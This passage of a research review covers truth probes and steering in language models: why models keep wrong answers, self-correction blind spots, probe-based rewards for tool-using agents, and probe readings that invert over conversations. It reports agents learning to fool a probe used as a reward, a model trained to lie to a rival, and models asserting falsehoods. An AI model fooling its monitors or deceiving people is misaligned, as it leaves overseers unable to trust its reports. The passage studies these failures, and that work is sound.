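| Copied from the steered run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
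|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 10% | 7% |
| Attention weights | 59% | 9% | 7% |
| Value vectors of the answer's last token | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| *Full steering* | 97% | 90% | 58% |

Looking harder at the answer thus has little effect by itself. What matters is the content that later tokens receive from it. (For OLMo, the researchers had to use more than three times the usual steering strength in this test, which may be why full steering did worse than copying the value vectors.)

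### Errors in arithmetic

Yang and Jia also tried the direction on 188 problems from GSM8K that Llama 8B had answered wrongly. GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in each solution, and they steered the model at that token and the nine before it. In one problem, a 200 GB download restarts from the beginning after reaching 40%. The original solution counted only 60% of the file as left to download. When steered towards "false", the model wrote the same 60% but then added that the download had to start again, and reached the right answer.

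With this push, 37.8% of the solutions ended in the right answer. But 17.6% also did after a push towards "true", which should have made the model less likely to correct itself. Almost any disturbance will correct some solutions when all of them started out wrong, so the difference of about 20 points is a better estimate of the direction's effect.

Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, gained at most 4 points by steering whole chains of reasoning. The results do not conflict, because Yang and Jia selected only failed solutions and knew where each error was. Timing seems to matter a great deal, but a system in use would have to find the error first.

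### Training models to retract

Fine-tuning makes models retract far more often, without any steering. Yang and Jia added "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones, and trained the models on these sentences. On new birthplace questions, the share of wrong answers retracted rose to 85% for Llama, 79% for Qwen and 85% for OLMo. The share of Llama's retractions that were of wrong answers fell from 90% to 78%. Assuming equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this implies that Llama now rejected roughly a quarter of its right ones.

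Without retraining, the original probes separated right from wrong answers better after fine-tuning than before. The original steering directions still worked. Steering the fine-tuned Llama towards "false" made it reject every wrong answer to a birthplace question, and steering it towards "true" reduced the share it rejected to 28%. Yang and Jia infer that the training made the model's momentary belief more accurate and did not merely teach it a phrase.

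That inference is plausible, but the better probe scores could also have another explanation. The fine-tuned model has to give a verdict immediately after every answer, so it has to prepare that verdict in its hidden state at the end of the answer. A probe that detects verdicts would score better for this reason alone.

Another kind of training uses probes to set the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to repair false claims in long factual answers. Probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model chose in a separate prompt whether to maintain, retract or correct each one. The reward came from other probes, which scored these repairs using the original model's hidden states.

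Using the best of 32 attempted repairs for each claim, the method reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The repairs themselves contributed 13 points, and inserting them into the running text, where they could influence later sentences, contributed 35. A retraction can therefore prevent further errors as well as fix an existing one, but an outside detector has to prompt these retractions.

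### Belief, commitment or a decision to retract

The argument that models keep wrong answers because they believe them depends on what the probe detects. If it detects a decision to retract that is already in the hidden state, its success would be unsurprising and would not show that the model believes the answers it keeps.

Some of the evidence counts against this. The probe's training examples contained no retractions. Yang and Jia also built a direction from actual retractions on birthplace questions, and it worked less well. It led Llama to retract 73% of its wrong birthplace answers, compared with 93% for the truth direction, and 66% of its wrong family answers, compared with 77%. More than half of the birthplace retractions it produced were odd continuations of the name, such as "'s friend" or "'s son". The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the researchers had few retractions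 to build the direction from. The arithmetic results are stronger evidence, because there the truth direction changed how the model solved the problem.

The probe might detect commitment, a readiness to stand by an answer whether or not the model represents it as true. This is harder to rule out. Steering can't separate commitment from belief, because reducing a model's commitment should also lead to more retractions. The experiment does not appear to have been directly replicated yet. In the closest independent test, Lu fitted directions to correctness alone, and on a new subject these ranked endorsed errors above rejected right answers, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87.

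When Lu stayed within one subject and used separate directions for correctness and verdicts, the correctness direction ranked these conflicting cases better than chance in only one of eight tests, so changing the subject was not the only cause. He notes that the signal that did transfer may reflect endorsement or commitment as well as monitoring of correctness.

Lu's result supports part of Yang and Jia's account by giving an independent reason to expect a probe trained on correctness to follow the model's current attitude to its answer. But it also makes "belief" a risky name for that attitude. Instructing a model to give a false answer and defend it could separate belief from commitment. A probe for belief should score the answer as false, while a probe for commitment should score it like a true answer that the model intends to keep.

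Lee offers some evidence of a general readiness to change answers. He trained a probe only on wrong answers, to distinguish those the model kept after an objection from those it corrected, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When replies were short, this worked in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.69. The probe also added information beyond the model's initial confidence, but not when the models had 1,024 tokens to reply. The retractions Yang and Jia studied were immediate and followed short answers, so they more closely resemble the short replies.

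### What the probe may miss

The argument also requires that a high score means the model has not registered the error. The probe predicts retraction, so it detects something relevant, but the model could still register the error in a way the probe misses.

Yang and Jia's own work suggests that Llama's hidden states contained considerable information about correctness, although the model retracted only about a quarter of its wrong answers. The probe that guided their selective steering, trained on right and wrong answers of the same kind as those it judged, was 82% accurate for Llama. Part of that accuracy may come from how they assembled the examples. Because the models gave too few right answers, Yang and Jia added some from the reference lists, and a probe could learn to recognise answers the model would not have produced.

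Even if the information is real, the model may never use it to judge its answer. For example, a person's name might activate facts about their birthplace, and a probe trained on enough birthplace questions could learn to use those facts. This would resemble the unused correct values that Karim and colleagues found in copying tasks.

In the experiment, the internal reading that controls retraction usually classifies an unretracted error as true. This doesn't show that the model has no knowledge of the error, because other parts of the hidden state may carry evidence that it is false. Whether the model "registers" the error then depends on whether that evidence only has to be readable or also has to influence what the model writes.

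### The same error attributed to someone else

Another explanation of missing retractions is that models treat errors differently depending on who appears to have made them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. For example, when the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 came from the user, a model corrected it, but when the claim was already in its own turn, the model ended its reply. He calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

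blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model has a blind spot of 75% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error but only 20% of the time when the model made it. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

These models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of the errors. But that knowledge was tested in another context, as it was with Yang and Jia's separate questions, so the results do not show whether the hidden state marks an error as false when the error appears in the model's own turn. Whom the error is attributed to might even help determine what the model believes at that moment.

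The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. He treats this as a lower bound on the share that the models knew enough to catch.

Tsui also found a direction for this difference by taking the average hidden state when the error was the model's and subtracting the average when it was the user's. Removing some of this direction at the last token of the error made Llama and Qwen models correct their "own" errors more often, while removing a random direction of the same length generally had little effect.

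This intervention is very similar to Yang and Jia's, so the two directions may partly coincide. Measuring the angle between them would not be enough to tell. Lee found a cosine similarity of 0.785 between two directions for changing an answer, but directions fitted to shuffled labels also reached 0.6 to 0.9. A better test would be to steer along Tsui's direction and check whether the reading of Yang and Jia's probe changes.

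Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, but it hardly moved the hidden state along Tsui's direction. The shift was 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, while his steering used strengths from 1 to 3 on the same scale. Evidently, at least two things can trigger a correction, and a model can correct itself without first representing the claim as someone else's.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a similar effect in AI agents. Agents named and rejected a false claim from their own reasoning more often when the researchers presented it, word for word, as if it came from an external source. Telling the agents to distrust themselves did not have this effect. The agents often worked out the right answer but left the false claim in place without comment. This fits silent knowledge better than Yang and Jia's results do, although an agent can also solve the problem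 again correctly without registering that the earlier claim was false.

### Reasoning models and the effect of training

Yang and Jia's models had no training in long reasoning, so their low rates of retraction may not hold for models that have it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the data used for such training. The typical example contained none in ordinary instruction data, but 30 in one set of reasoning data and 170 in another. When he fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 had a slightly negative blind spot on mathematics, meaning it did a little better when the error was its own. But on trivial questions, the 8-billion-parameter version still reached the right answer 91% of the time after a user's error and only 46% after its own.

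The length limit on a model's reply also affects how often it corrects itself. Lee found that after a user objected, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when limited to 96 tokens and 43% when allowed 1,024, even with its reasoning mode switched off. In short replies, models may therefore fail to retract some wrong answers because they lack the space to work out the correction. A correction worked out this way would not require any error signal at the time of the original answer.

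Models that reason at length may still register that an answer is wrong without saying so. Zhang and colleagues could tell from hidden states whether intermediate answers were right, but the models often failed to act on that information. The distilled R1 models studied by Phan and colleagues often reached the right answer without correcting an inserted error. Yang and Jia's test has not settled the question for these models, because that would require taking the same three measurements at each intermediate answer.

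Training can also change how often a model admits failure without any clear change in its ability. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran training 20 times on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a puzzle in which it must reach a target using four numbers. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, and the reward now depended only on solving the puzzle. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped the calculations, which slightly altered the rounding, and the models admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures.

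Feng and colleagues also looked for the point where admissions failed to appear. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report of failure made admissions more frequent and more consistent across models. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not make them more consistent. In this setting, a cue to begin the report mattered more than information about the failure. The researchers did not probe for momentary belief, and they state that their results cannot show whether a silent model missed its error or recognised it without saying so.

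## Agent runs that continue from wrong steps

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and reading the results. Each step usually consists of a thought, a tool call and its result, and all three stay in the context for later steps. An error that the model doesn't take back can do more damage in an agent run than in a short factual answer, because the agent then acts on it. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that judge such steps, notes that even strong models often fail because an early mistake spreads through a long run.

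Such errors also make probes harder to trust. Researchers often train probes on steps that follow correct text, but once an agent has made a mistake, every later step follows text that contains it. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested probes in this situation, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They concluded that the model's hidden states then reflect whether a step agrees with the preceding text, rather than whether the step is right.

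### The same step after two prefixes

The researchers used runs from two collections of tool-using tasks, taking all 229 tasks in GTA and 1,000 from ToolBench, which covers more than 16,000 online tools. The probe scored the last step of each run. The researchers picked an earlier step at random and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite it with a plausible error, which could be a faulty inference, a misused tool, a misread result or reliance on outdated information. They left everything else unchanged, including the last step, so any change in the probe's score must come from the rewritten step.

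They trained linear probes only on clean runs and tested them on both versions. Probes on hidden states lost much of their AUROC when the prefix was contaminated. Probes on attention lost less, although they were worse on clean prefixes.

For each attention head, the attention probes use four summary numbers: the largest attention weight, the spread of the weights, the share of attention that goes to the prefix and the share that goes to the step itself. (In EleutherAI's *attention probes*, the term means something else, a probe that learns how to weight the hidden states of different tokens.)

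On ToolBench, hidden-state probes were about 85% to 90% accurate when the error was in the step just before the judged one, but only 60% to 68% when it was seven or more steps back. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's belief settles around the error as the run continues. But the steps in between came from the clean run, so they don't build on the error and might even weaken its effect. Also, only long runs can have an error that far back, and long runs may be harder to judge with or without an error. Accuracy on the clean versions of the same runs would show how much of the decline is due to length.

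The matched pairs can't show how much of the rewritten step's effect comes from the error and how much from the rewriting itself. For example, if GPT-4o-mini changed a tool call, the result of the original call still followed it, a mismatch that a real run would not contain. A third version of each run, in which GPT-4o-mini reworded the step without adding an error, would have separated the two effects.

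### Fitting the prefix and advancing the task

To explain the drop, Kim and colleagues distinguish two properties of a step. A step has belief-consistency if it fits the prefix, and grounded correctness if it makes real progress on the task.

Suppose a user asks what a five-night hotel stay will cost. The booking tool returns "180 euros for two nights", and the agent misreads this and writes that the room costs 180 euros a night. The next step could be either of these:

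- The agent multiplies 180 by 5 and gets 900 euros. This fits what it has just written, but it is wrong.
- The agent multiplies 90 by 5 and gets 450 euros. This contradicts what it has just written, but it is right.

The second step, multiplying 90 by 5, repairs the misreading. Without the misreading, the same step would have been both consistent and correct, so training a probe only on clean runs cannot teach it to distinguish consistency from correctness.

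The researchers built a diagnostic set in which correctness and consistency conflict. It contains wrong steps that read smoothly and right steps that contradict a contaminated prefix. A probe that detects correctness should rank the right steps higher, giving an AUROC well above 0.5, while one that detects consistency should rank them lower. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below 0.5, the attention probe scored well above 0.5, and a probe trained on both kinds of feature scored near 0.5.

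A score clearly below 0.5 supports the claim that these probes follow consistency, but a score of about 0.5 doesn't, since a probe that detected nothing relevant would also score about 0.5.

The paper also describes the wrong steps in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they follow a contaminated prefix and carry its error forward, like the 900 euros in the example. In the appendix, they follow a clean prefix and only waste a turn, for instance by looking up information the agent already has. If the appendix is correct, the test never compares a repair with a step that builds on an error, so the conclusion that the probes would reward such steps is an extrapolation.

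### What the attention features measure

Kim and colleagues believe that attention is more robust because it shows where the model gets its information. In the hotel example, the model might attend to the tool's result before correcting the error, and to its own misreading before repeating it.

This is plausible, but the four summary numbers can't show it. The tool's result and the misreading are both in the prefix, so attention to either one raises the same number. The share of attention on the prefix and the share on the step itself are also nearly the same measurement, because they should add up to 1. This probably explains why the full detector reached an AUROC of 0.822 on ToolBench with either share alone, compared with 0.824 with all four numbers. Both shares also depend on the step's length, because a short step has few tokens of its own to attend to. The study includes no baseline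 based on length or wording to rule this out.

The contrast between attention and hidden states is also less sharp than it seems, because the model computes its attention weights from hidden states. Any information about correctness in the weights must also be in those hidden states, though a linear probe may not be able to read it from one token.

The hidden-state probes used only the last layer or the last four. The last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, so it seems a poor place to look for a judgement about the step just finished. The DeepMind study of Gemma read the model's judgement from about halfway through its layers. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) likewise reports that probes on middle layers can detect kinds of tool-calling error they were not trained on. The diagnostic result may therefore hold only for late layers.

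### Correcting the probe

PAIR, the detector that gives the paper its name, combines the two sources in two stages. An ordinary linear probe on the hidden state gives a consistency score, and a second linear classifier combines that score with the attention features a:

s_final = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + c × s_consistency + b))

The researchers trained the second stage on a mixture of clean and contaminated runs. They intend it to leave the consistency score alone when the prefix is clean and correct it when the prefix is contaminated. However, the formula can't switch between the two, because c, the weight on the consistency score, is the same for every prefix. Suppose c is 3, and the consistency score is 0.9 for the step that leads to 900 euros and 0.2 for the repair. This gives the wrong step a lead of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so PAIR ranks the repair higher only if the attention features give the repair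 a lead of more than 2.1. PAIR is a weighted sum of the two kinds of evidence, and its design doesn't guarantee that it keeps the first probe's performance on clean prefixes.

The table shows how well several detectors separated right steps from wrong ones, as AUROC.

| Detector | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.897 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, average over the step | 0.885 | 0.737 |
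| Hidden states and attention in one probe | 0.898 | 0.760 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.903 | 0.777 |
| PAIR | 0.922 | 0.813 |

Kim and colleagues report a score of 0.922 for PAIR on GTA, only slightly better than the 0.908 of a probe on the last four layers' hidden states. In a separate experiment on the choice of attention features, what appears to be the same detector scored 0.910 on GTA and 0.824 on ToolBench. PAIR's lead over the probe on GTA is therefore about as large as the unexplained difference between PAIR's two GTA scores. Its lead on ToolBench is more convincing.

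PAIR also generalised to kinds of error left out of the second stage's training. AUROC on the omitted kinds fell by at most 0.025 when the researchers left out one of the four, and by at most 0.032 when they left out two. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all four kinds from similar instructions, so they may share traces that errors in real runs lack. The researchers also sort the wrong steps in this test by the kind of error in their prefix, but don't report how many right steps had contaminated prefixes. If few did, PAIR could score well by detecting contaminated prefixes rather than wrong steps.

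### PAIR as a training reward

Kim and colleagues built PAIR mainly to train agents. They used GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times (four here) and learns to favour attempts that earn more reward than the group's average. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't show which steps helped. PAIR can score every step in about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with about 500 for a call to GPT-4o-mini.

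Using the score directly worked less well, because attempts at the same task tended to receive similar scores. The researchers therefore added a bonus for steps that score above the average of the earlier steps in the run, s̄:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit(s) + 5(s − s̄)))

Here s is PAIR's score after slight smoothing, and logit(s) is ln(s / (1 − s)). If the earlier steps averaged 0.5, a step that scores 0.7 gets a reward of 0.86, and one that scores 0.3 gets 0.14. The bonus raised the success rate from 23.0% to 24.9% on GTA and from 41.5% to 45.0% on ToolBench. The next table compares these results with those from other rewards.

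| Reward | GTA, success | ToolBench, success |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Hidden state, last token | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| Attention, all layers | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

PAIR had the highest average on both sets, but the GTA results are very noisy. Only 53 GTA tasks counted towards the score, so PAIR's lead over the GPT-4o-mini judge is about half a task, and its lead over the ordinary reward is between three and four tasks. The standard deviation between training runs on GTA was 4 to 6 percentage points. The researchers also tested the model every 50 training steps and reported the best result, which inflates the scores if they chose it on the same tasks.

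If hidden-state probes penalise repairs, they should make poor rewards. This held on GTA, where the last-token probe did worse than rewarding only the final answer. On ToolBench, the last-token probe did about as well as the final-answer reward. The attention probe did worse there, although it was slightly better at detecting wrong steps. Kim and colleagues did not count how often the trained agents repaired an error, which would have tested their explanation most directly.

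The training runs also showed a weakness of using any probe as a reward, which is that the model may learn to fool it. At a higher learning rate, PAIR's scores reached their extremes within 100 steps and success on the tasks fell sharply. The researchers chose a learning rate low enough that the model "does not learn to fool the probe" within 500 steps, though it might still have done so in a longer run. Other ways of using probes in training carry the same risk, as a later section discusses.

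### Would training on contaminated prefixes help?

The diagnostic result describes what probes learn from clean runs, and the hidden states may contain more than that. If a probe scores well below 0.5, the hidden states must even contain something that separates repairs from wrong steps, since reversing the probe's scores would rank most pairs correctly. But a reversed probe would simply favour steps that contradict the prefix, and it would fail on clean runs. Simplifying a little, there are four cases:

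| Prefix | Step fits the prefix | Step contradicts the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Wrong |
| Contains an error | Wrong | Right |

If the hidden state contains only two separate signals, one for whether the step fits and one for whether the prefix is correct, no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. The probe's score (w · h + b) adds the contributions of the two signals, so the scores for the two right cases must have the same total as the scores for the two wrong ones. The probe therefore can't give both right cases a positive score and both wrong ones a negative score. It can succeed on a balanced mixture of all four only if the hidden state also contains a signal for whether the step itself is right. Retraining the probe on such a mixture is therefore a good test. Success on new tasks would be evidence of an error signal that survives contamination, while failure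 would suggest that no such signal is linearly readable at that layer.

Kim and colleagues may have partly run this test already. They write in the main text that they trained PAIR's first stage on clean runs, but in the appendix that they used clean and contaminated runs together. Without a comparison of the two training setups on the diagnostic set, we can't tell whether adding contaminated runs helped.

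Zhang and colleagues' classifiers for intermediate answers give some reason for optimism, because they worked well on a model's own unedited reasoning, which included some answers that came after earlier mistakes. But the researchers did not separately score those answers, which may have been a small minority.

Real failed runs would avoid the problems of constructed errors. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses such runs to train a linear probe that identifies the one step where each run went wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies probes after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and compares runs of the same task, so that a probe can't score well just by recognising hard tasks. These papers' labels mark the failing step or the outcome of the run. To test whether an error signal survives,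 researchers would also have to label each step after the first mistake as repeating the error, repairing it or not depending on it.

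## Truth directions that shift during a conversation

A truth direction can help detect snowballing only if it continues to represent the same thing as the text gets longer. Kim and colleagues' results on contaminated agent steps suggest that it may not. Before the work on agents, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) had studied this problem in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by measuring how much a probe's score for one sentence depends on the sentences before it.

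### How earlier sentences move a probe

Each of their prompts contains one or more premises and a conclusion. One prompt asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Its premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and its conclusion is that "June" is the right answer. Every statement ends with the word "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers ran each conclusion with both endings, applied the probe at the last word and combined the two scores:

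p(h) = [1 + p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)] / 2

x⁺ is the hidden state at "correct" and x⁻ is the hidden state at "incorrect". The premise effect is the difference between p(h) for the conclusion with its premises and p(h) for the conclusion alone.

For Meta's Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on conclusions without premises gave conclusions that stood alone an average of 0.50. Adding the premises raised the average to 0.78 for conclusions that follow from them and lowered it to 0.24 for conclusions that contradict them. This is not a fault in itself, since a good judge of truth should take evidence into account. But irrelevant text also moved the probe. When the researchers replaced the premises with strings of random letters, the score changed by about as much, on average, as it did with the real premises. Training the probe on prompts with premises roughly halved this effect. (These are averages of ratios,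 so conclusions on which the real premises had little effect could inflate them.)

The researchers also labelled the premises "incorrect" to test whether the model would follow the label or its own evaluation of the premise. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B followed the label more than the original did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. The premises here came from the prompt, but if the same applies to the model's own assertions, it would encourage snowballing.

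Their last experiment changed hidden states in Llama 2 13B without changing the text. They moved the hidden states of premises labelled "correct" towards "false" along the truth direction. The scores of conclusions that follow from the premises fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and the scores of conclusions that contradict them rose. The model was therefore not simply copying the shift forward, which would have moved both kinds of conclusion the same way. Instead, the position of an earlier claim along the direction helps determine where later claims fall. This is one possible internal mechanism for snowballing, because a false claim that the model represents as true would make whatever follows from it look truer. The effect is modest, so much of an earlier claim's influence on later ones probably takes other routes.

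A statement's score can also change because the truth direction turns while the statement's representation stays the same. A different direction then best separates true statements from false ones, and the old probe measures something else. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared truth directions fitted with and without a relevant context. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers but never reached zero, and it was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training.

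Such angles are easy to overinterpret, because a direction can still work on conversations when it is almost at a right angle to the one fitted on them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied a different property, whether a question leaves out information needed to answer it. In a Granite model, the direction fitted on single questions was 81 degrees from the one fitted on conversations, yet it still reached an AUROC of 0.789 on conversations. Removing the model's own replies from the context raised the AUROC to 0.829 and reduced the angle to 79 degrees, so the replies account for only a small part of the difference in direction.

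### Truth readings over a whole conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied a truth direction at successive points in longer exchanges. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right, and they filtered the results by hand. Half of the right answers are "yes", so a probe can't score well just by favouring that word. Some questions are general, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

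The researchers put each question to Gemma twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and took the hidden state at that word. The probe thus scores both answers, including the one Gemma would not have given. They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. Suppose the right answer to one question scores 2 and the wrong answer −1, and for a second question they score 0.5 and 1. The differences are 3 and −0.5, which add up to a margin of 2.5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2 for the first question and 0 and 1 for the second, the margin becomes −4, so the probe now tends to score wrong answers as truer than right ones. A drift that lowers every score equally leaves the margin unchanged.

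Lampinen and colleagues began with a probe fitted on questions with no preceding conversation. They then told Gemma that it was "opposite day," instructed it to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and gave two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the probe's margin turned negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer was expected, which is normally the true one.

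To correct this, the researchers fitted a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to score the true answer higher even when the instructions called for the false one. They used it for their main experiments, in which they replayed finished conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The table shows how often Gemma itself then answered correctly.

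| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's margin changed in the same way, staying roughly constant for general facts but becoming negative for questions about each conversation's topic. So the probe did not detect a true belief behind Gemma's false answers, because its reading had shifted to agree with the text. The chakras result is clearer than the consciousness result, since the "right" answers about consciousness assume that Gemma is not conscious.

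The choice of layer may exaggerate the contrast between general facts and topic questions. Lampinen and colleagues selected the layer partly by how well the probe handled general facts inside the same conversations, which favours layers where those facts stay stable. The layer can greatly affect what a probe detects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. But when Lampinen and colleagues compared layers, the probe did better on general facts than on topic questions at every layer where it worked.

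### What the inversion depends on

Gemma had not written either conversation, so the inversion might have been a reaction to unfamiliar text. To test this, the researchers reran the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing the replies, changing the user's messages slightly where its replies required it. The readings shifted in a similar way, so at least for this topic, the effect also occurs when the earlier claims are the model's own.

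In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. The researchers also added one more exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions then recovered considerably but did not become clearly positive. The margin for questions about general facts unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

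Fiction shifted the readings much less than the conversations did. When Gemma's earlier reply was a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings barely moved. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved them more. Reading false content is therefore not enough for the full effect, which seems to require that the model appears to have asserted it. The stories also differ from the conversations in other ways, such as having only one exchange.

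The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker inversion, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to their context, or the smallest may follow long conversations poorly. Outside the Gemma family, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result, in Qwen3 14B. That model answered just 52% of the consciousness questions correctly with no prior conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

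Steering also became less predictable. The researchers fitted a separate direction, at the token before the answer, that predicts whether the right answer is "yes". With no conversation in the context, pushing Gemma along this direction led to more "yes" answers. After the chakras conversation, the same push led to more "no" answers to the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still favoured "yes". The direction may have continued to represent the true answer while Gemma's role in the chakras conversation led it to answer the opposite, but the experiment does not test this. Whatever the reason, a push that makes a model more truthful at the start of a conversation could make it less truthful later.

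### A probe frozen after the first answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, looked for a similar drift in exchanges much more ordinary than the long, strange Gemma conversations. In these, a user responds once to a short factual answer. Tran fitted a linear probe to predict whether a model's first answers were right, then froze it and applied it to the answers given after the user's next message. The probe uses the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the words of the answer. The user might ask the model to answer again, agree with it, or challenge it with either a wrong answer or the right one.

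On 200 TriviaQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its errors when asked again, and 81 answers stayed wrong. The next table shows the average change in the probe's score.

| User's message | What happened to the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | Stayed wrong | +0.38 |
| Supplies a wrong answer | Stayed wrong | +0.27 |
| Supplies a wrong answer | Right to wrong | −0.35 |
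| Supplies the right answer | Wrong to right | +0.64 |

Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. But a truth probe's score should also rise when a wrong answer becomes right and fall when a right one becomes wrong, so the evidence against the score tracking truth comes from the answers that stayed wrong. The third row is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the score simply follows the model's current answer, because the score fell when the model adopted a new wrong answer.

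These scores come from the same questions Tran used to fit the probe. The probe separated right from wrong first answers perfectly on those questions, so wrong answers started with scores so low that almost any change would be a rise. Two checks address this. Probes fitted to shuffled labels showed almost no rise in Qwen2.5-7B. And when Tran refitted the probe without the tested questions, scores for answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again still rose by 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39).

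The score rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset on the original questions, but the result was much less general on held-out questions. There, only Llama-3-8B supported the Qwen2.5-7B result, with a smaller rise of 0.20. The change was close to zero for Qwen2-7B and negative for Mistral and Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-14B, it depended on whether the user asked again or agreed.

Qwen2.5-7B repeated exactly the same answer in 67 of the 81 cases, and the score still rose by an average of 0.40 in those cases, so better wording does not explain the rise. A repeated answer is also more probable, since the model can copy it from the context, but changes in probability were only weakly related to changes in the probe's score. The same false claim can therefore get a higher truth score from a fixed probe simply because it comes later in the conversation.

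None of this shows that Qwen had registered the errors. Unlike Yang and Jia, Tran did not select answers that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. Qwen also corrected none of its answers when asked the 81 questions again in a new chat, although this is expected of a model that always writes its most probable token.

### Changed belief, adopted role or failed probe

There are three competing explanations when a probe starts to score false answers as true. The context may have changed the model's beliefs. The model may have adopted a role and be representing what its character would assert, while its own knowledge stays intact. Or the probe may always have tracked something other than truth that matched it only in the data used to fit the probe.

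Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how the probe can be at fault. In a game, the prompt gives the value of a secret flag, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true value and the required answer always match, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be detecting either. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. In the last layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, as if the model had replaced the truth with its lie. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same hidden states.

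The true value was therefore still present despite the inverted score. However, the prompt states the flag, so the second probe may only be detecting a retained copy of it. The result also does not show that the model uses the information, since steering along the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Lampinen and colleagues had already tried much the same remedy by including opposite-day questions in the training data, and their probe still inverted. But those questions only train a probe to ignore an explicit instruction to answer falsely, which may not help with a character who sincerely asserts false things. The probe's readings for general facts stayed stable, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that a long conversation disrupts the probe altogether.

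Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation. The readings changed with the speaker in the two-sided argument, moved back when the model began to criticise itself, and hardly changed after stories. A belief that reverses with every message would be a strange kind of belief. The role explanation is also compatible with a failed probe, because a probe that detects what the current speaker would assert does not measure truth, even if it usually gives the right result. (Whether a false answer given in a role is insincere is a question for a later section.)

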